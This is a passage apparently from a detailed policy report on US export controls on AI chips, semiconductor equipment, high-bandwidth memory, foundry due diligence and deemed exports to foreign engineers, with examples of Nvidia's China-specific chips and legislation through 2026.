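| Lower (3A090.b) | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Exporting an upper-band data center chip to China requires a license, with a presumption of denial. Sellers may export lower-band chips there under a new license exception called Notified Advanced Computing, but they must have a written purchase order and notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and the other departments then have 25 days to decide whether the seller can use the exception, which never covers military buyers.

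BIS added density because buyers can get around a limit on each chip by using more chips. Suppose a designer splits the H100 into four equal pieces and sells them separately. Each piece has a TPP of 3,958, below the main limit, and a buyer could link four of them to recover the original speed. But each piece also has only a quarter of the area, so its density is still 19.4 and it stays in the upper band.

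If the designer splits the chip into ten pieces, each has a TPP of 1,583 and falls outside both bands. The buyer has to connect ten times as many chips, each with its own memory and wiring. The density limit makes this workaround more expensive but does not fully prevent it.

### Nvidia's chips under the new limits

The next table applies the formulas to Nvidia's specifications and published die sizes. The figures for the H20, L20 and L2, which Nvidia was preparing for China, appeared in press reports in November 2023, within weeks of the rule.

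| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Sold for data centers | Treatment for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes | Upper band, license |
| H100, H800 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes | Upper band, license |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | Yes | Outside 3A090 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Yes | Outside 3A090 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | Yes | Outside 3A090 |
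| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 | No | Notification |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 609 | 7.7 | No | Outside 3A090 |

The A800 and H800 lost their exemption because the new test did not depend on their links. The three replacements each stay below a different limit: the H20 below a TPP of 2,400, the L20 below a density of 3.2, and the L2 below a TPP of 1,600.

The H20 is the most powerful of the three and close to the fastest one-piece chip the rule allows without restriction. The machines that print circuits onto silicon can expose at most about 858 square millimeters at a time. A chip of that size with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 2.8, which is inside the lower band, so a designer has to keep the TPP under 2,400 to avoid the restrictions. The H20's TPP is 1.3 percent below that limit.

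Nvidia made the H20 from the same large die as the H100 but switched off most of the arithmetic capacity, leaving it with about 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). The unused silicon still counts as area, which keeps the performance density low.

Nvidia's chips for China closely followed the rules. After BIS limited the speed of data transfer between chips in 2022, Nvidia sold China the H800, which had slower links but full computing speed. BIS limited computing speed a year later, and Nvidia then offered the H20, which computes much more slowly but keeps the full 900 gigabytes per second between chips.

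The H20 also kept its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which neither test measured. HBM is stacked memory placed beside an AI chip to feed it data quickly. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of it, moving 4 terabytes per second, while the H100 has 80 gigabytes at about 3.35 terabytes per second. When a finished model answers a user, the chip often spends more time fetching data than calculating, so an H20 can do better at this work than its TPP suggests. Its low TPP hurts training more, because training needs far more arithmetic. GAO criticized MTOPS in 2000 for leaving out memory, and TPP leaves it out too. BIS did not require licenses for the H20 until April 2025.

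### Chips sold for games

After BIS removed the transfer speed condition, it relied on a chip's purpose to spare gaming cards. 3A090 does not cover a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centers. If the TPP is 4,800 or more, such a chip can still go to China under the notification procedure.

The RTX 4090 has a TPP of 5,285, so Nvidia could not keep selling it in China as before. In December 2023 Nvidia introduced the RTX 4090 D there, with fewer active processors and a TPP of 4,707, about 2 percent under the limit. A data center chip with the same TPP and density would be in the upper band.

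The exemption makes sense for gamers, but it depends on how the maker presents the product. A gaming card can also do AI work, and in late 2023 press reports described Chinese workshops rebuilding RTX 4090s to fit into servers. The harm is limited because the card lacks fast links to other cards, which makes it poorly suited to training the largest models. BIS asked for suggestions on a better definition of a chip not meant for data centers, so that 3A090 would not cover more and more consumer products as hardware improves.

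BIS also asked whether engineers could build a limit into the hardware. In one version, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data quickly with each other but could send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte per second outside the group. Each chip would check the others' digital signatures, using keys locked inside tamperproof circuits. A company could then train small and medium models, but linking thousands of these chips to train a very large one would be impractically slow.

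Sellers could export these products without a license. The idea returned to the 2022 concern with links between chips, but it applied to groups of chips instead of single chips, and large-scale training depends more directly on the group. BIS asked how long such designs would take to develop, what they would cost and whether anyone would buy them.

### More countries and a test of ownership

The 2022 limits applied to China, and soon after to Macau. BIS wrote in 2023 that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad, and that it wanted to block routes through third countries.

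BIS therefore required licenses for the three groups of countries that raise security, missile or arms-embargo concerns, except for countries it treats as close partners. This extended the requirement to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, among others. For most of these countries, BIS set a presumption of approval, meaning officials normally grant the license. The presumption of denial remained for Macau and the countries under an arms embargo.

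A second test is the buyer's ownership. If a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a country under an arms embargo, it needs a license to get these chips anywhere in the world. BIS said it was aiming at Chinese cloud providers that could set up servers abroad and train AI models there.

The rule still let Chinese companies rent time on chips that someone else owned. A commenter on the 2022 rule had warned of this, and BIS replied that it shared the concern and was considering what to do.

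Foundries often don't know how fast a customer's chip will be, so BIS gave them a warning sign. If a Chinese customer orders a chip with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors (the A100 has about 54 billion), the foundry should assume that a license is probably required unless it can show otherwise. Alongside the chip limits, BIS issued controls on chipmaking tools and on the work of American citizens abroad, which affected foundries and factories more directly.

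### The industry's objections

BIS received 43 comments on the 2022 rule and answered them in October 2023 under 78 topics. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the American chip industry by revenue, commented on the new rule in January 2024. Several of its points repeated objections that BIS had already considered.

The association's main complaint was that foreign companies were removing American parts from their products. Even customers unaffected by the rules were buying elsewhere because they feared delays or unpredictable future controls. The letter described the "small yard" as growing ever broader.

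BIS had heard a similar warning about the foreign direct product rules and declined to narrow them, reasoning that less advanced goods could still matter to security. It promised to watch for signs that foreign companies were avoiding American parts. It also required exporters to identify controlled chips on their invoices, so that foreign manufacturers would know what they had bought. This helps manufacturers that are unsure of the current rules but does not address fears about future ones.

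The second objection was that American companies had to refuse customers whom foreign competitors could still supply. The association argued that even allies with similar lists of controlled goods had no equivalent of the American end-use and end-user rules. BIS shared the concern about unequal treatment and said it would submit the new chip entries to the Wassenaar Arrangement. This was unlikely to succeed, because Wassenaar decides by consensus and Russia is a member.

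The association also warned that losing sales abroad could leave companies with less money for research on their next products. China bought 35 percent of the chips that American companies sold in 2022, but that figure covers chips of every kind, including the ordinary ones in cars and appliances, so it greatly overstates the sales that the limits on AI chips put at risk. The warning applies more strongly to Nvidia, which sold the controlled products.

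Others complained about speed and consultation. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. In response to complaints that the rules were too complicated, BIS simplified the chip calculation and listed exactly which other entries the limits affected. It did not settle what "headquartered" means. The association asked whether BIS intended an objective test, such as where a company is incorporated, or a judgment based on several factors. BIS had asked for public comments on the same question.

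The association also wanted BIS, once it had approved one company's product, to speed up approval of comparable products from competitors. It asked for a public register of the kinds of product that had received licenses. BIS had told an earlier commenter that the law restricts what it can release about individual applications. A register by product type might avoid that problem, though in a market with very few sellers it could still reveal who held a license.

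The association argued that controlling only the very best chips gives Chinese competitors little reason to spend heavily on catching up, because the market they would gain is small and the best chips keep improving. It said that covering weaker chips too makes the protected market much larger, so Chinese companies can earn enough there to pay for better products. By this reasoning, the lower band of October 2023 carried more risk for the United States than the upper one.

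As evidence of Chinese progress, the association pointed to the 7-nanometer chip that a Chinese foundry had made for Huawei's new phone in 2023. Chinese manufacturing had advanced despite the controls, but the chip was about five years behind TSMC, which had begun mass production at that level in 2018. Neither fact is enough to determine how much money the controls had sent to Chinese companies.

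BIS accepted part of the argument, writing in 2023 that the restrictions might give Chinese suppliers a chance to fill gaps in the market. It said it had tried to limit the controls to essential items that China could not yet make, and it asked the public for evidence of what Chinese companies could now produce.

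## Chipmaking tools, memory and foundries

A buyer who cannot import a chip may be able to make it, so BIS included chipmaking equipment alongside AI chips in the October 2022 rule. It later added memory, more kinds of tools and the work that foundries do for other companies. Blocking the sale of a machine also has a longer effect than blocking the sale of a chip, because a lithography machine can stay in use for 20 years or more, and a Chinese factory that cannot buy one loses years of output.

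### How an AI chip is made

Engineers describe what a chip should do, and electronic design automation software works out how to arrange billions of transistors. Most of this software comes from the American companies Synopsys and Cadence and from a US-based Siemens subsidiary.

A factory, or fab, then builds the circuit in layers on a disk of silicon. For each layer, a deposition tool lays down a thin film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, and an etching tool removes the film that the pattern leaves exposed. An advanced chip takes hundreds of these steps.

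The light a machine uses largely determines how fine a pattern it can print. Most advanced fabs once relied on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the best of which are immersion models, with water between the lens and the silicon. The newest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A fab without EUV can still print very fine lines by splitting one pattern into several exposures, but this takes more steps and usually produces more faulty chips.

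The memory is a separate product. Its makers etch thousands of holes through each memory chip, fill them with metal and stack eight or more chips. A packaging plant then mounts the stacks beside the processor.

| Step | What needs a US license for China | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Software for the newest transistor type, called gate-all-around | August 2022 |
| Lithography | EUV machines | Before 2022 |
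| Lithography | The better immersion DUV machines | October 2023 |
| Deposition | Tools for certain metal layers, then many more types | October 2022, October 2023, December 2024 |
| Etching | Tools for the newest transistor shapes | October 2023 |
| Memory stacking | HBM sold on its own, and tools that etch holes through memory chips | December 2024 |
| Manufacturing and packaging for outside designers | Advanced chips, unless the foundry or packager can overcome a presumption | January 2025 |

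### The equipment rules of 2022 and 2023

The October 2022 rule listed only a few deposition tools, but its end-use control covered anything subject to the EAR if the seller knew it would help a Chinese fab make advanced chips. BIS defined these as processors at the 16/14-nanometer generation or better, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and working memory (DRAM) with features of 18 nanometers or less. A replacement valve could therefore need a license for one Chinese fab but not for another.

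Sellers asked BIS to name the fabs. In December 2024, BIS added more of them to the Entity List and published warning signs to help sellers spot the rest. One is a fab that says it makes older chips but orders tools for advanced ones. Another is a pair of connected buildings where only one makes advanced chips. BIS treats the two as a single site unless the exporter can show that the other building isn't involved in making them.

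In October 2023, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) replaced the short list of tools with a longer one and extended it from China to Macau and the other countries under an arms embargo. The rule brought in immersion lithography partly by changing one constant. American controls already covered machines that could print features of 45 nanometers or less, a size that exporters calculate with a formula:

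Smallest feature = wavelength × K ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and K represents how far engineers can push the printing process. ASML's immersion machines use 193-nanometer light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. With the old K of 0.35, the result was 50 nanometers, so the machines fell outside the limit. BIS lowered K to 0.25, which reduced the result to 36 nanometers.

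To exclude older models, BIS added a test of how accurately a machine lines up each layer with the one below. The controls covered machines with an error of 2.4 nanometers or less and were strictest for those with an error of 1.5 or less.

### Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea

American companies lead in several kinds of deposition, etching and inspection tools, but none makes immersion or EUV lithography machines. ASML and the Japanese company Nikon make all the immersion machines, and Tokyo Electron competes with American firms in deposition and etching. Without allied controls, Chinese fabs could have replaced many American tools and kept buying the lithography machines they needed most.

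The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring licenses for 23 types of equipment that July, without naming China. The Netherlands had kept ASML from sending EUV machines to China since 2019, and in September 2023 it began requiring export licenses for the company's more advanced immersion models.

Two older immersion models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, remained outside the Dutch controls. Washington claimed authority over them because they contained American parts. BIS reduced the minimum share of such parts needed for US jurisdiction to zero when these machines were going to an advanced Chinese fab, but exempted any country that controlled the machines itself. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of both models, which gave Washington the control it wanted.

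Chinese fabs bought heavily from chipmaking tool suppliers while the rules were taking shape. China accounted for about 14 percent of ASML's revenue in 2022 and 36 percent in 2024. Some of these purchases were orders ASML could not fill earlier, and many of the machines were for ordinary chips. Still, the figures support BIS's argument that advance notice leads to stockpiling.

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's largest chipmakers, operate large memory fabs in China. In October 2023 BIS gave those fabs standing approval to receive everything subject to the EAR except EUV equipment and certain related items, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Authorizations Expanded for Chinese Facilities of Korean Companies*. It withdrew the approval, effective at the end of 2025, along with that of a fab in Dalian formerly owned by Intel. BIS then created a new type of license for fabs (BIS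 2026). The companies could still receive American equipment, but they now depended on licenses that officials could limit or decline to renew.

### The rules of December 2024

On December 2, 2024, BIS issued its largest package of equipment controls, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*. The rule (BIS, 2024) and its companion added 24 types of tools and three types of software to the controls. The descriptions are narrow. For example, exporting a tool that etches holes through memory chips requires a license if the holes are at least ten times as deep as they are wide, the tool cuts more than 7 micrometers a minute, and its results vary by less than 2 percent across the silicon wafer. BIS believed that older processes did not need such deep holes, and that fabs needed the speed and evenness for mass production.

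The package also contained two new foreign direct product rules. BIS had found that Chinese companies were still buying foreign tools that depended on American technology. Suppose a South Korean company builds an etching machine to its own design. Some fab made the chips that control the machine's motors and sensors, almost certainly with at least one American-derived tool. BIS treats this as a warning sign that the whole machine falls under its rules. In 2020 it had claimed authority over chips made for Huawei with American-derived tools. The new rules extended that claim to machines containing chips made with such tools.

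Because nearly every modern machine contains a chip, BIS limited the rules by tool and customer. One rule covers the most advanced tools going to any buyer in China or another embargoed country. The other covers a longer list that includes less advanced tools, but applies only to companies marked with a special footnote on the Entity List.

BIS also largely exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, because their governments could impose their own controls on the tools. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia were not among them. American toolmakers have factories in Singapore and Malaysia, so the rules limited their ability to supply China from there.

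BIS added 140 organizations to the Entity List at the same time (*Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024). It gave the special footnote to nine of the new entries and seven existing ones (BIS, 2024). For these companies, officials would generally consider an application case by case if an uncontrolled foreign tool could do the same job. This was a limited return to the foreign availability test of the 1990s, which BIS had declined to apply to Huawei.

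One listed company could also buy older equipment under a new license exception. Its suppliers had to notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report each installation and confirm every year that the equipment was not making advanced chips. BIS acknowledged that carefully targeted controls tend to be more complicated than broad ones.

The controls also cover Chinese companies that make chip tools. Since 2022, sellers have needed a license to supply certain parts for developing or producing chipmaking equipment in China. The 2024 package clarified that this applies even if another company first builds the parts into a foreign-made component. It also removed an exemption for equipment that works on finished silicon, because a supplier could have described a part as being for packaging and sent it to a maker of more sensitive tools.

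### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. Suppose a chip runs a language model whose parameters, the numbers learned in training, fill 70 gigabytes. To produce each word or part of a word for a single user, the chip has to read nearly all of them. An H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can produce at most about 48 words or parts of words a second, however fast its arithmetic is. When the chip serves several users at once, it can use each reading for all of them, but it must then also store and fetch a record of every conversation.

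Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and the American firm Micron, make almost all HBM. Before December 2024, a Chinese chip designer could buy it from them and combine it with a Chinese processor. BIS closed this route with a new entry, 3A090.c, based on the following measure:

Memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area in square millimeters

Exporting high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to China requires a license if its memory bandwidth density is above 2 GB/s per square millimeter, with a presumption of denial for Chinese companies. The table gives the density of typical products, calculated from approximate areas.

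| Memory | Gigabytes per second | Area (mm²) | Density | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, for graphics cards | 64 | 168 | 0.4 | Outside 3A090.c |
| HBM2 | 256 | 92 | 2.8 | License or exception |
| HBM2E | 460 | 110 | 4.2 | License |
| HBM3 | 819 | 121 | 6.8 | License |

The memory threshold is clearer than the processor thresholds because the gap between HBM and ordinary memory is wide. According to BIS, every kind of HBM in production in 2024 exceeded the limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. BIS limited bandwidth density rather than total bandwidth because designers could otherwise have avoided the control by using more, smaller stacks at little extra cost. The density limit on processors serves a similar purpose.

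Sellers from the United States and allied countries can use a license exception for HBM with a density below 3.3. They must send it directly to the packaging plant, and the finished product must generally stay below the limits on AI chips. If the packaging plant returns the finished chips to the seller, the seller must count the memory stacks and investigate if more than 1 percent are missing.

The control covers only memory sold on its own. Once a packager mounts HBM beside a processor, whether the product needs a license depends on the processor's performance. Nvidia could therefore still ship HBM to China inside the H20 for a few more months, although Chinese companies could no longer freely buy the same memory separately. Customers could use the memory in the H20 but could not easily remove it for use elsewhere.

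The December package also changed the definition of an advanced DRAM fab. The old test measured only the size of a chip's features, but a manufacturer could also store more data in the same area by redesigning the memory cell or stacking chips. The new test measures the area of each cell and the memory per square millimeter, so HBM production now qualifies. BIS said it wanted to prevent future workarounds and did not intend to change which fabs the rule currently affected.

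### Design software, restricted and released

Chip design programs usually run on licenses that expire, which the vendor renews by sending a software key. The December 2024 package specified that a key needs the same authorization as the program it unlocks. A company that BIS puts on the Entity List may therefore be unable to renew software it obtained legally. Without this provision, software restrictions would have had little effect on existing customers.

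In late May 2025 the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens by letter that they needed licenses to supply design software to China. About 16 percent of Synopsys's revenue and 12 percent of Cadence's came from China. The department withdrew the requirement in early July, after the United States and China agreed to ease several trade restrictions, including Chinese limits on rare earth exports.

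The episode lasted about six weeks, too short to show how well Chinese companies could design chips without American software. It showed that the government could impose and remove a control of this size with a few letters. Older restrictions, such as the one on software for gate-all-around transistors, stayed in force.

### What a foundry has to assume

Controls on Chinese fabs do not prevent a Chinese company from ordering chips in Taiwan. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, later estimated that TSMC had produced nearly three million of the dies.

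The 2023 rules had already given foundries a warning sign for such orders. In January 2025, with BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the agency went further and put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. A foundry or packaging company must now presume that a processor is a controlled data center chip if it belongs to the 16/14-nanometer generation or better or has non-planar transistors. This covers a large share of modern processors, including those in phones. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* sets out three ways to overcome the presumption:

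1. The designer is on a BIS list of approved companies or qualifies as an authorized designer.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attests that it is below a set size.
3. An approved packaging company does this instead.

The size test sets a limit of 30 billion transistors. A foundry can estimate a chip's count without understanding the design by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process fits into each square millimeter. At about 91 million transistors per square millimeter, typical of TSMC's first 7-nanometer process, a chip reaches the limit at about 330 square millimeters. Phone processors are much smaller than that, while the A100 is two and a half times that size. For chips without HBM, the rule raises the limit to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

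This rule is easier to apply than one that requires the foundry to work out who will use a chip. But it burdens designers with no connection to China, who have to prove their products are harmless. It also relies on enforcement. In 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, a member of the House asked the administration to enforce a Biden-era rule on chipmakers' checks of their customers, which appears to be this one.

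In November 2026, the same BIS rule that restricted rented computing power also narrowed the ways to overcome the presumption. Morrison Foerster explains that foundries and packagers now have fewer options when the designer is neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Holland & Knight adds that only designers based in Taiwan or in two groups of mostly allied countries can qualify as authorized. This most notably affects Israeli companies, which face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

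Lee (2026), in the Korean-language *US Closes "Fast Track" for AI Chips Routed Through Southeast Asia*, writes that the change is meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries. Previously, a shell company in Singapore could send a small enough chip through an approved packager without becoming an approved designer. The change also hurts South Korean foundries and packagers, which had used this route to handle foreign designers' orders quickly.

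### Servicing and the MATCH Act

A lithography machine needs regular adjustment and replacement parts, so a fab that can't get them gradually loses output. US rules bar American toolmakers from servicing equipment in Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. ASML and Tokyo Electron can still service theirs, even machines their governments would no longer let them sell, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*. American companies therefore lose the service income while much of the equipment keeps running.

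In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the MATCH Act to align allied controls with American ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill's two main provisions would ban sales of immersion DUV machines to all of China and restrict equipment, spare parts and technical support for every fab belonging to five Chinese companies: Huawei, the foundries SMIC and Hua Hong, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. An early version also included a China-wide ban on tools that etch at very low temperatures, but an amendment removed it.

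Existing controls often depend on what an individual fab makes. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), supporters of the bill argue that a company can buy equipment for an older fab and later move it to an advanced one. Restricting whole companies would stop this but would also cut off equipment for ordinary chips.

The bill would give the US government 150 days to persuade allies to adopt equivalent controls. If they refused, the government would have to apply American rules to their companies' products. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, reports that Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" and that the Dutch foreign minister and the EU trade commissioner also objected. China has an interest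 in publicizing the dispute, but the Dutch objection is consistent with the 2024 arrangement, in which the Netherlands accepted stricter controls in return for administering them itself.

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense act, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, under a late change, foreign toolmakers would need American permission to service restricted machines instead of facing an outright ban. The effect will depend on how readily officials grant permission.

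The bill would also make the existing equipment controls much harder to loosen, because a future president could not simply withdraw them. The 1997 statute on computer exports had a similar effect.

### What Chinese factories can make

China's total chip output has kept growing. Government statisticians counted about 451 billion chips in 2024, 22 percent more than in 2023. The total is a poor measure of the controls' effect, though, because nearly all were ordinary chips for products such as cars and appliances, and the controls deliberately spare most of those chips.

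Estimates of Huawei's AI chip output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double its output for 2025.

Even an accurate count would not show how much Chinese fabs could produce. Each 910C contains two large dies, and TechInsights found TSMC dies in the samples it examined. The nearly three million dies in Heim's estimate would be enough for more than a million 910Cs, before packaging losses. Some of Huawei's growth therefore reflects a failure to control orders at TSMC and is little evidence of whether the equipment controls worked.

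The quality of Chinese manufacturing is better evidence. In December 2025 TechInsights examined a Huawei phone chip made with SMIC's newest process and found that its transistors were still less densely packed than those made with TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometer processes. TSMC had begun mass production of 5-nanometer chips in 2020. SMIC had improved without EUV machines but was still at least five years behind, about as far as in 2023. Reuters reported that month that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made working chips.

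ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, according to Eastland, down from 36 percent in 2024. Controls probably contributed to the fall, but so did the earlier stockpiling and strong demand from AI chipmakers elsewhere.

Memory may be the tighter limit on Chinese AI chips. The 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, and the samples that TechInsights opened used stacks from Samsung and SK Hynix. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in September 2025 that CXMT would be able to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for about 250,000 chips. Huawei's plan for 600,000 chips would require 4.8 million stacks. Chinese companies could cover the difference from stockpiles for a time. Huawei has also announced its own memory, but the first version moves only 1.6 terabytes per second, about half the speed of an H100's memory. CXMT, the company best placed to fill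 the gap, was still not on the Entity List in the spring of 2026.

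## Controls on people and know-how

A factory that obtains an etching machine still has to learn how to run it. Toolmakers station engineers in customers' plants, where they adjust gas flows, temperatures and timings until few enough chips are faulty. Much of what these engineers know is not in any manual. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser, and found that none succeeded from published papers alone. The ones that did succeed had been in contact with somebody whose laser already worked.

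SMIC gained know-how in advanced chipmaking in 2017 by hiring Liang Mong-song, a Taiwanese engineer who had helped develop advanced processes at TSMC and then at Samsung. By the end of 2019, SMIC was making 14-nanometer chips in volume. US controls on people did not apply to Liang's move because he was not an American. Those controls cover foreigners who learn controlled technology inside the United States and, since October 2022, Americans who help advanced Chinese chip plants.

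### A foreign engineer at an American chip company

Suppose a chip company in Oregon hires a Chinese citizen on a work visa to design processor cores. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not regulate hiring, so the company can employ her without asking the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). But if the company would need a license to send a technology to China, it also needs one to show her that technology, because showing it to her would be a "deemed export." The BIS *Deemed Export FAQs* justify this requirement by saying there is "no more effective way of disclosing sensitive technical information" than working side by side.

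The company can give her a finished processor to test, or compiled software to run, without a license, because the rule covers only technology and source code, the human-readable form of a program. Published papers are also exempt. The company does need a license to share its unpublished design files for a fast core, because older entries on the control list restrict that know-how for China. If she becomes a permanent resident of the United States or receives asylum, the rule no longer applies to her.

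The Deemed Export Advisory Committee's *The Deemed Export Rule in the Era of Globalization* (2007) describes how officials handled such applications. The company explained the engineer's skills and her ties to the United States and her home country. Other departments reviewed the application as usual, the FBI checked her name, and the CIA supplied what it knew. Excluding the time officials spent waiting for answers, an application took about 40 days in fiscal 2007, down from 87 in 2002.

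Approval usually came with conditions. One sample license from that period barred the employee from technology for chips with gates shorter than 13 nanometers and from any technology for making lithography equipment. She could not help design products above 0.4 weighted teraflops, although the limit for exporting a finished computer was then 0.75. She had to promise in writing not to pass the technology on, and the company had to tell BIS, if asked, when she changed her visa or left.

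The same engineer would probably need no license at a university, because most academic work counts as fundamental research. Scientists ordinarily publish the results of such research and have accepted no secrecy restrictions on it. It qualifies even if no journal accepts the paper. The policy dates from a 1985 directive by President Reagan, under which the government must classify federally funded research if it wants to control the results. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel had found that universities were a minor source of the technology reaching the Soviet Union.

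The exemption covers the results of research, but not always the equipment used to produce them. Berkeley Lab, a national laboratory in California, warns its staff that a manufacturer's confidential know-how about a controlled instrument may still need a license. A student may therefore be free to publish measurements from an instrument but not to read its internal design documents.

### Students, laboratories and country of birth

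In *High Performance Computers* (1999), the Cox committee found that the American nuclear weapons laboratories had barely used the deemed export rule. Commerce officials could not recall a single application from them, although foreigners used the laboratories' computers. The laboratories did not rate their machines in MTOPS.

Five universities also worked on the Energy Department's weapons simulation program, which gave hundreds of students and staff, as many as half of them foreign, access to the laboratories' computers. The committee suspected that some had links to foreign intelligence services but named none. It also complained that Chinese citizens with permanent residence had the same access as Americans and could return to China whenever they liked.

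The committee interpreted the law to mean that a foreigner who ran programs on a controlled computer, even over the internet, received a deemed export. The 2007 advisory committee described a narrower rule, which covered knowledge about a machine but not the machine itself.

In March 2004 the Commerce Department's inspector general proposed tightening the rule, in part by basing the license requirement on a person's country of birth instead of current citizenship. According to Physics Today, Edward Rice, who chaired an industry association, said this change was aimed at some 200,000 Chinese who had become Canadian citizens, many of them scientists, and could enter the United States without a visa.

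The inspector general's other main proposal was to change "and" to "or" in the EAR's rule on know-how for using a machine. The rule required a license only if the know-how covered operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul *and* refurbishing. Under the proposed change, a Chinese graduate student would have needed a license to learn to operate a controlled instrument, even without learning to overhaul it.

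The Bureau of Industry and Security (2005) published the proposals for comment and received 311 responses. CRA, the computing researchers' association, joined more than 300 science and university groups in opposing them, according to its *Commerce Department Wisely Rethinks Deemed Export Plan* (2006). Almost every comment on the birthplace test was hostile, according to AIP's *Commerce Department Withdraws Proposed Deemed Export Regulations* (2006). Universities and companies argued that foreign students would feel unwelcome and that the new definition of use would cover routine laboratory work.

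BIS withdrew both proposals on May 31, 2006, deciding that a person's chosen citizenship mattered more than their birthplace. The universities had won, but the inspector general's objection to the word "and" had some merit. The advisory committee later pointed out that two people could each learn three of the six activities without a license and together know everything about a machine.

The Commerce Department had set up that committee to review the whole system. Norman Augustine, the former head of the defense company Lockheed Martin, led it, and its members included university leaders and the chief executive of Applied Materials. The committee found that the government received only about 900 applications a year and had refused 24 in five years. Three companies had sent 54 percent of a recent batch, and only one violation had gone to trial. The committee concluded that many organizations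 either did not know about the rule or had found ways to avoid it.

The rule could have done harm despite the low refusal rate, because license conditions imposed much of the restriction and companies could avoid hiring people who needed a license. The committee made a stronger point when it noted that the United States was the only member of the international export control groups with such a rule. A foreign engineer whom an American company could not use might find work with a competitor in Germany.

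The committee proposed replacing the system with "high walls" around "small fields", 15 years before Jake Sullivan promised a small yard and a high fence. Officials would have refused access only to the most important military technologies, and trusted companies could have moved staff and knowledge freely between their own sites. The committee also proposed considering where people were born and had lived before when judging their loyalty, which appealed less to universities. The NFTC (2008), a trade association, and 11 other business groups wrote to the commerce secretary questioning whether the recommendations were practical. BIS never adopted the plan as a whole and still goes by a person's most recent citizenship.

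### Two decisions in October 2022

When BIS restricted advanced chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022, it left deemed exports, meaning releases of technology to foreign nationals in the United States, out of the new license requirements. The new rule therefore did not require a company to get a license before teaching a Chinese engineer in California to design the restricted AI chips. The company still needed a license to send the same technology to China, and the older controls on chip know-how remained.

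The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) explains why officials treated foreign employees leniently. They thought access to foreign talent helped national security more than the risk of leaks harmed it. Most public comments that BIS received in 2023 supported this choice. The inspector general did not dispute it but criticized BIS for relying on companies' internal safeguards without checking whether they worked. BIS agreed to do more to prevent leaks and planned further outreach to companies. Officials have not always been this lenient, and a June 2026 order on Anthropic's AI models covered the company's own foreign staff.

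BIS tightened the rules for Americans working in China. The EAR already barred US persons (citizens, permanent residents, people with asylum or refugee status, and American companies) from supporting foreign nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons programs. BIS applied this restriction to chips through a public version of an is-informed letter, notifying all US persons at once that certain work for advanced Chinese fabs could support weapons programs and therefore needed a license.

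The rule on US persons applies even when the item is not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), such as a Chinese machine without American parts or technology. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* requires a license for approving a delivery, carrying it out, or servicing the item afterward. Officials normally refuse applications but consider them case by case if an unrestricted item could do the same job.

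| What an American does | License under this rule |
|---|---|
| Approves delivery of a Shanghai toolmaker's etching machine to a fab that makes advanced chips | Yes |
| Arranges the truck or prepares the invoice for the same delivery | No |
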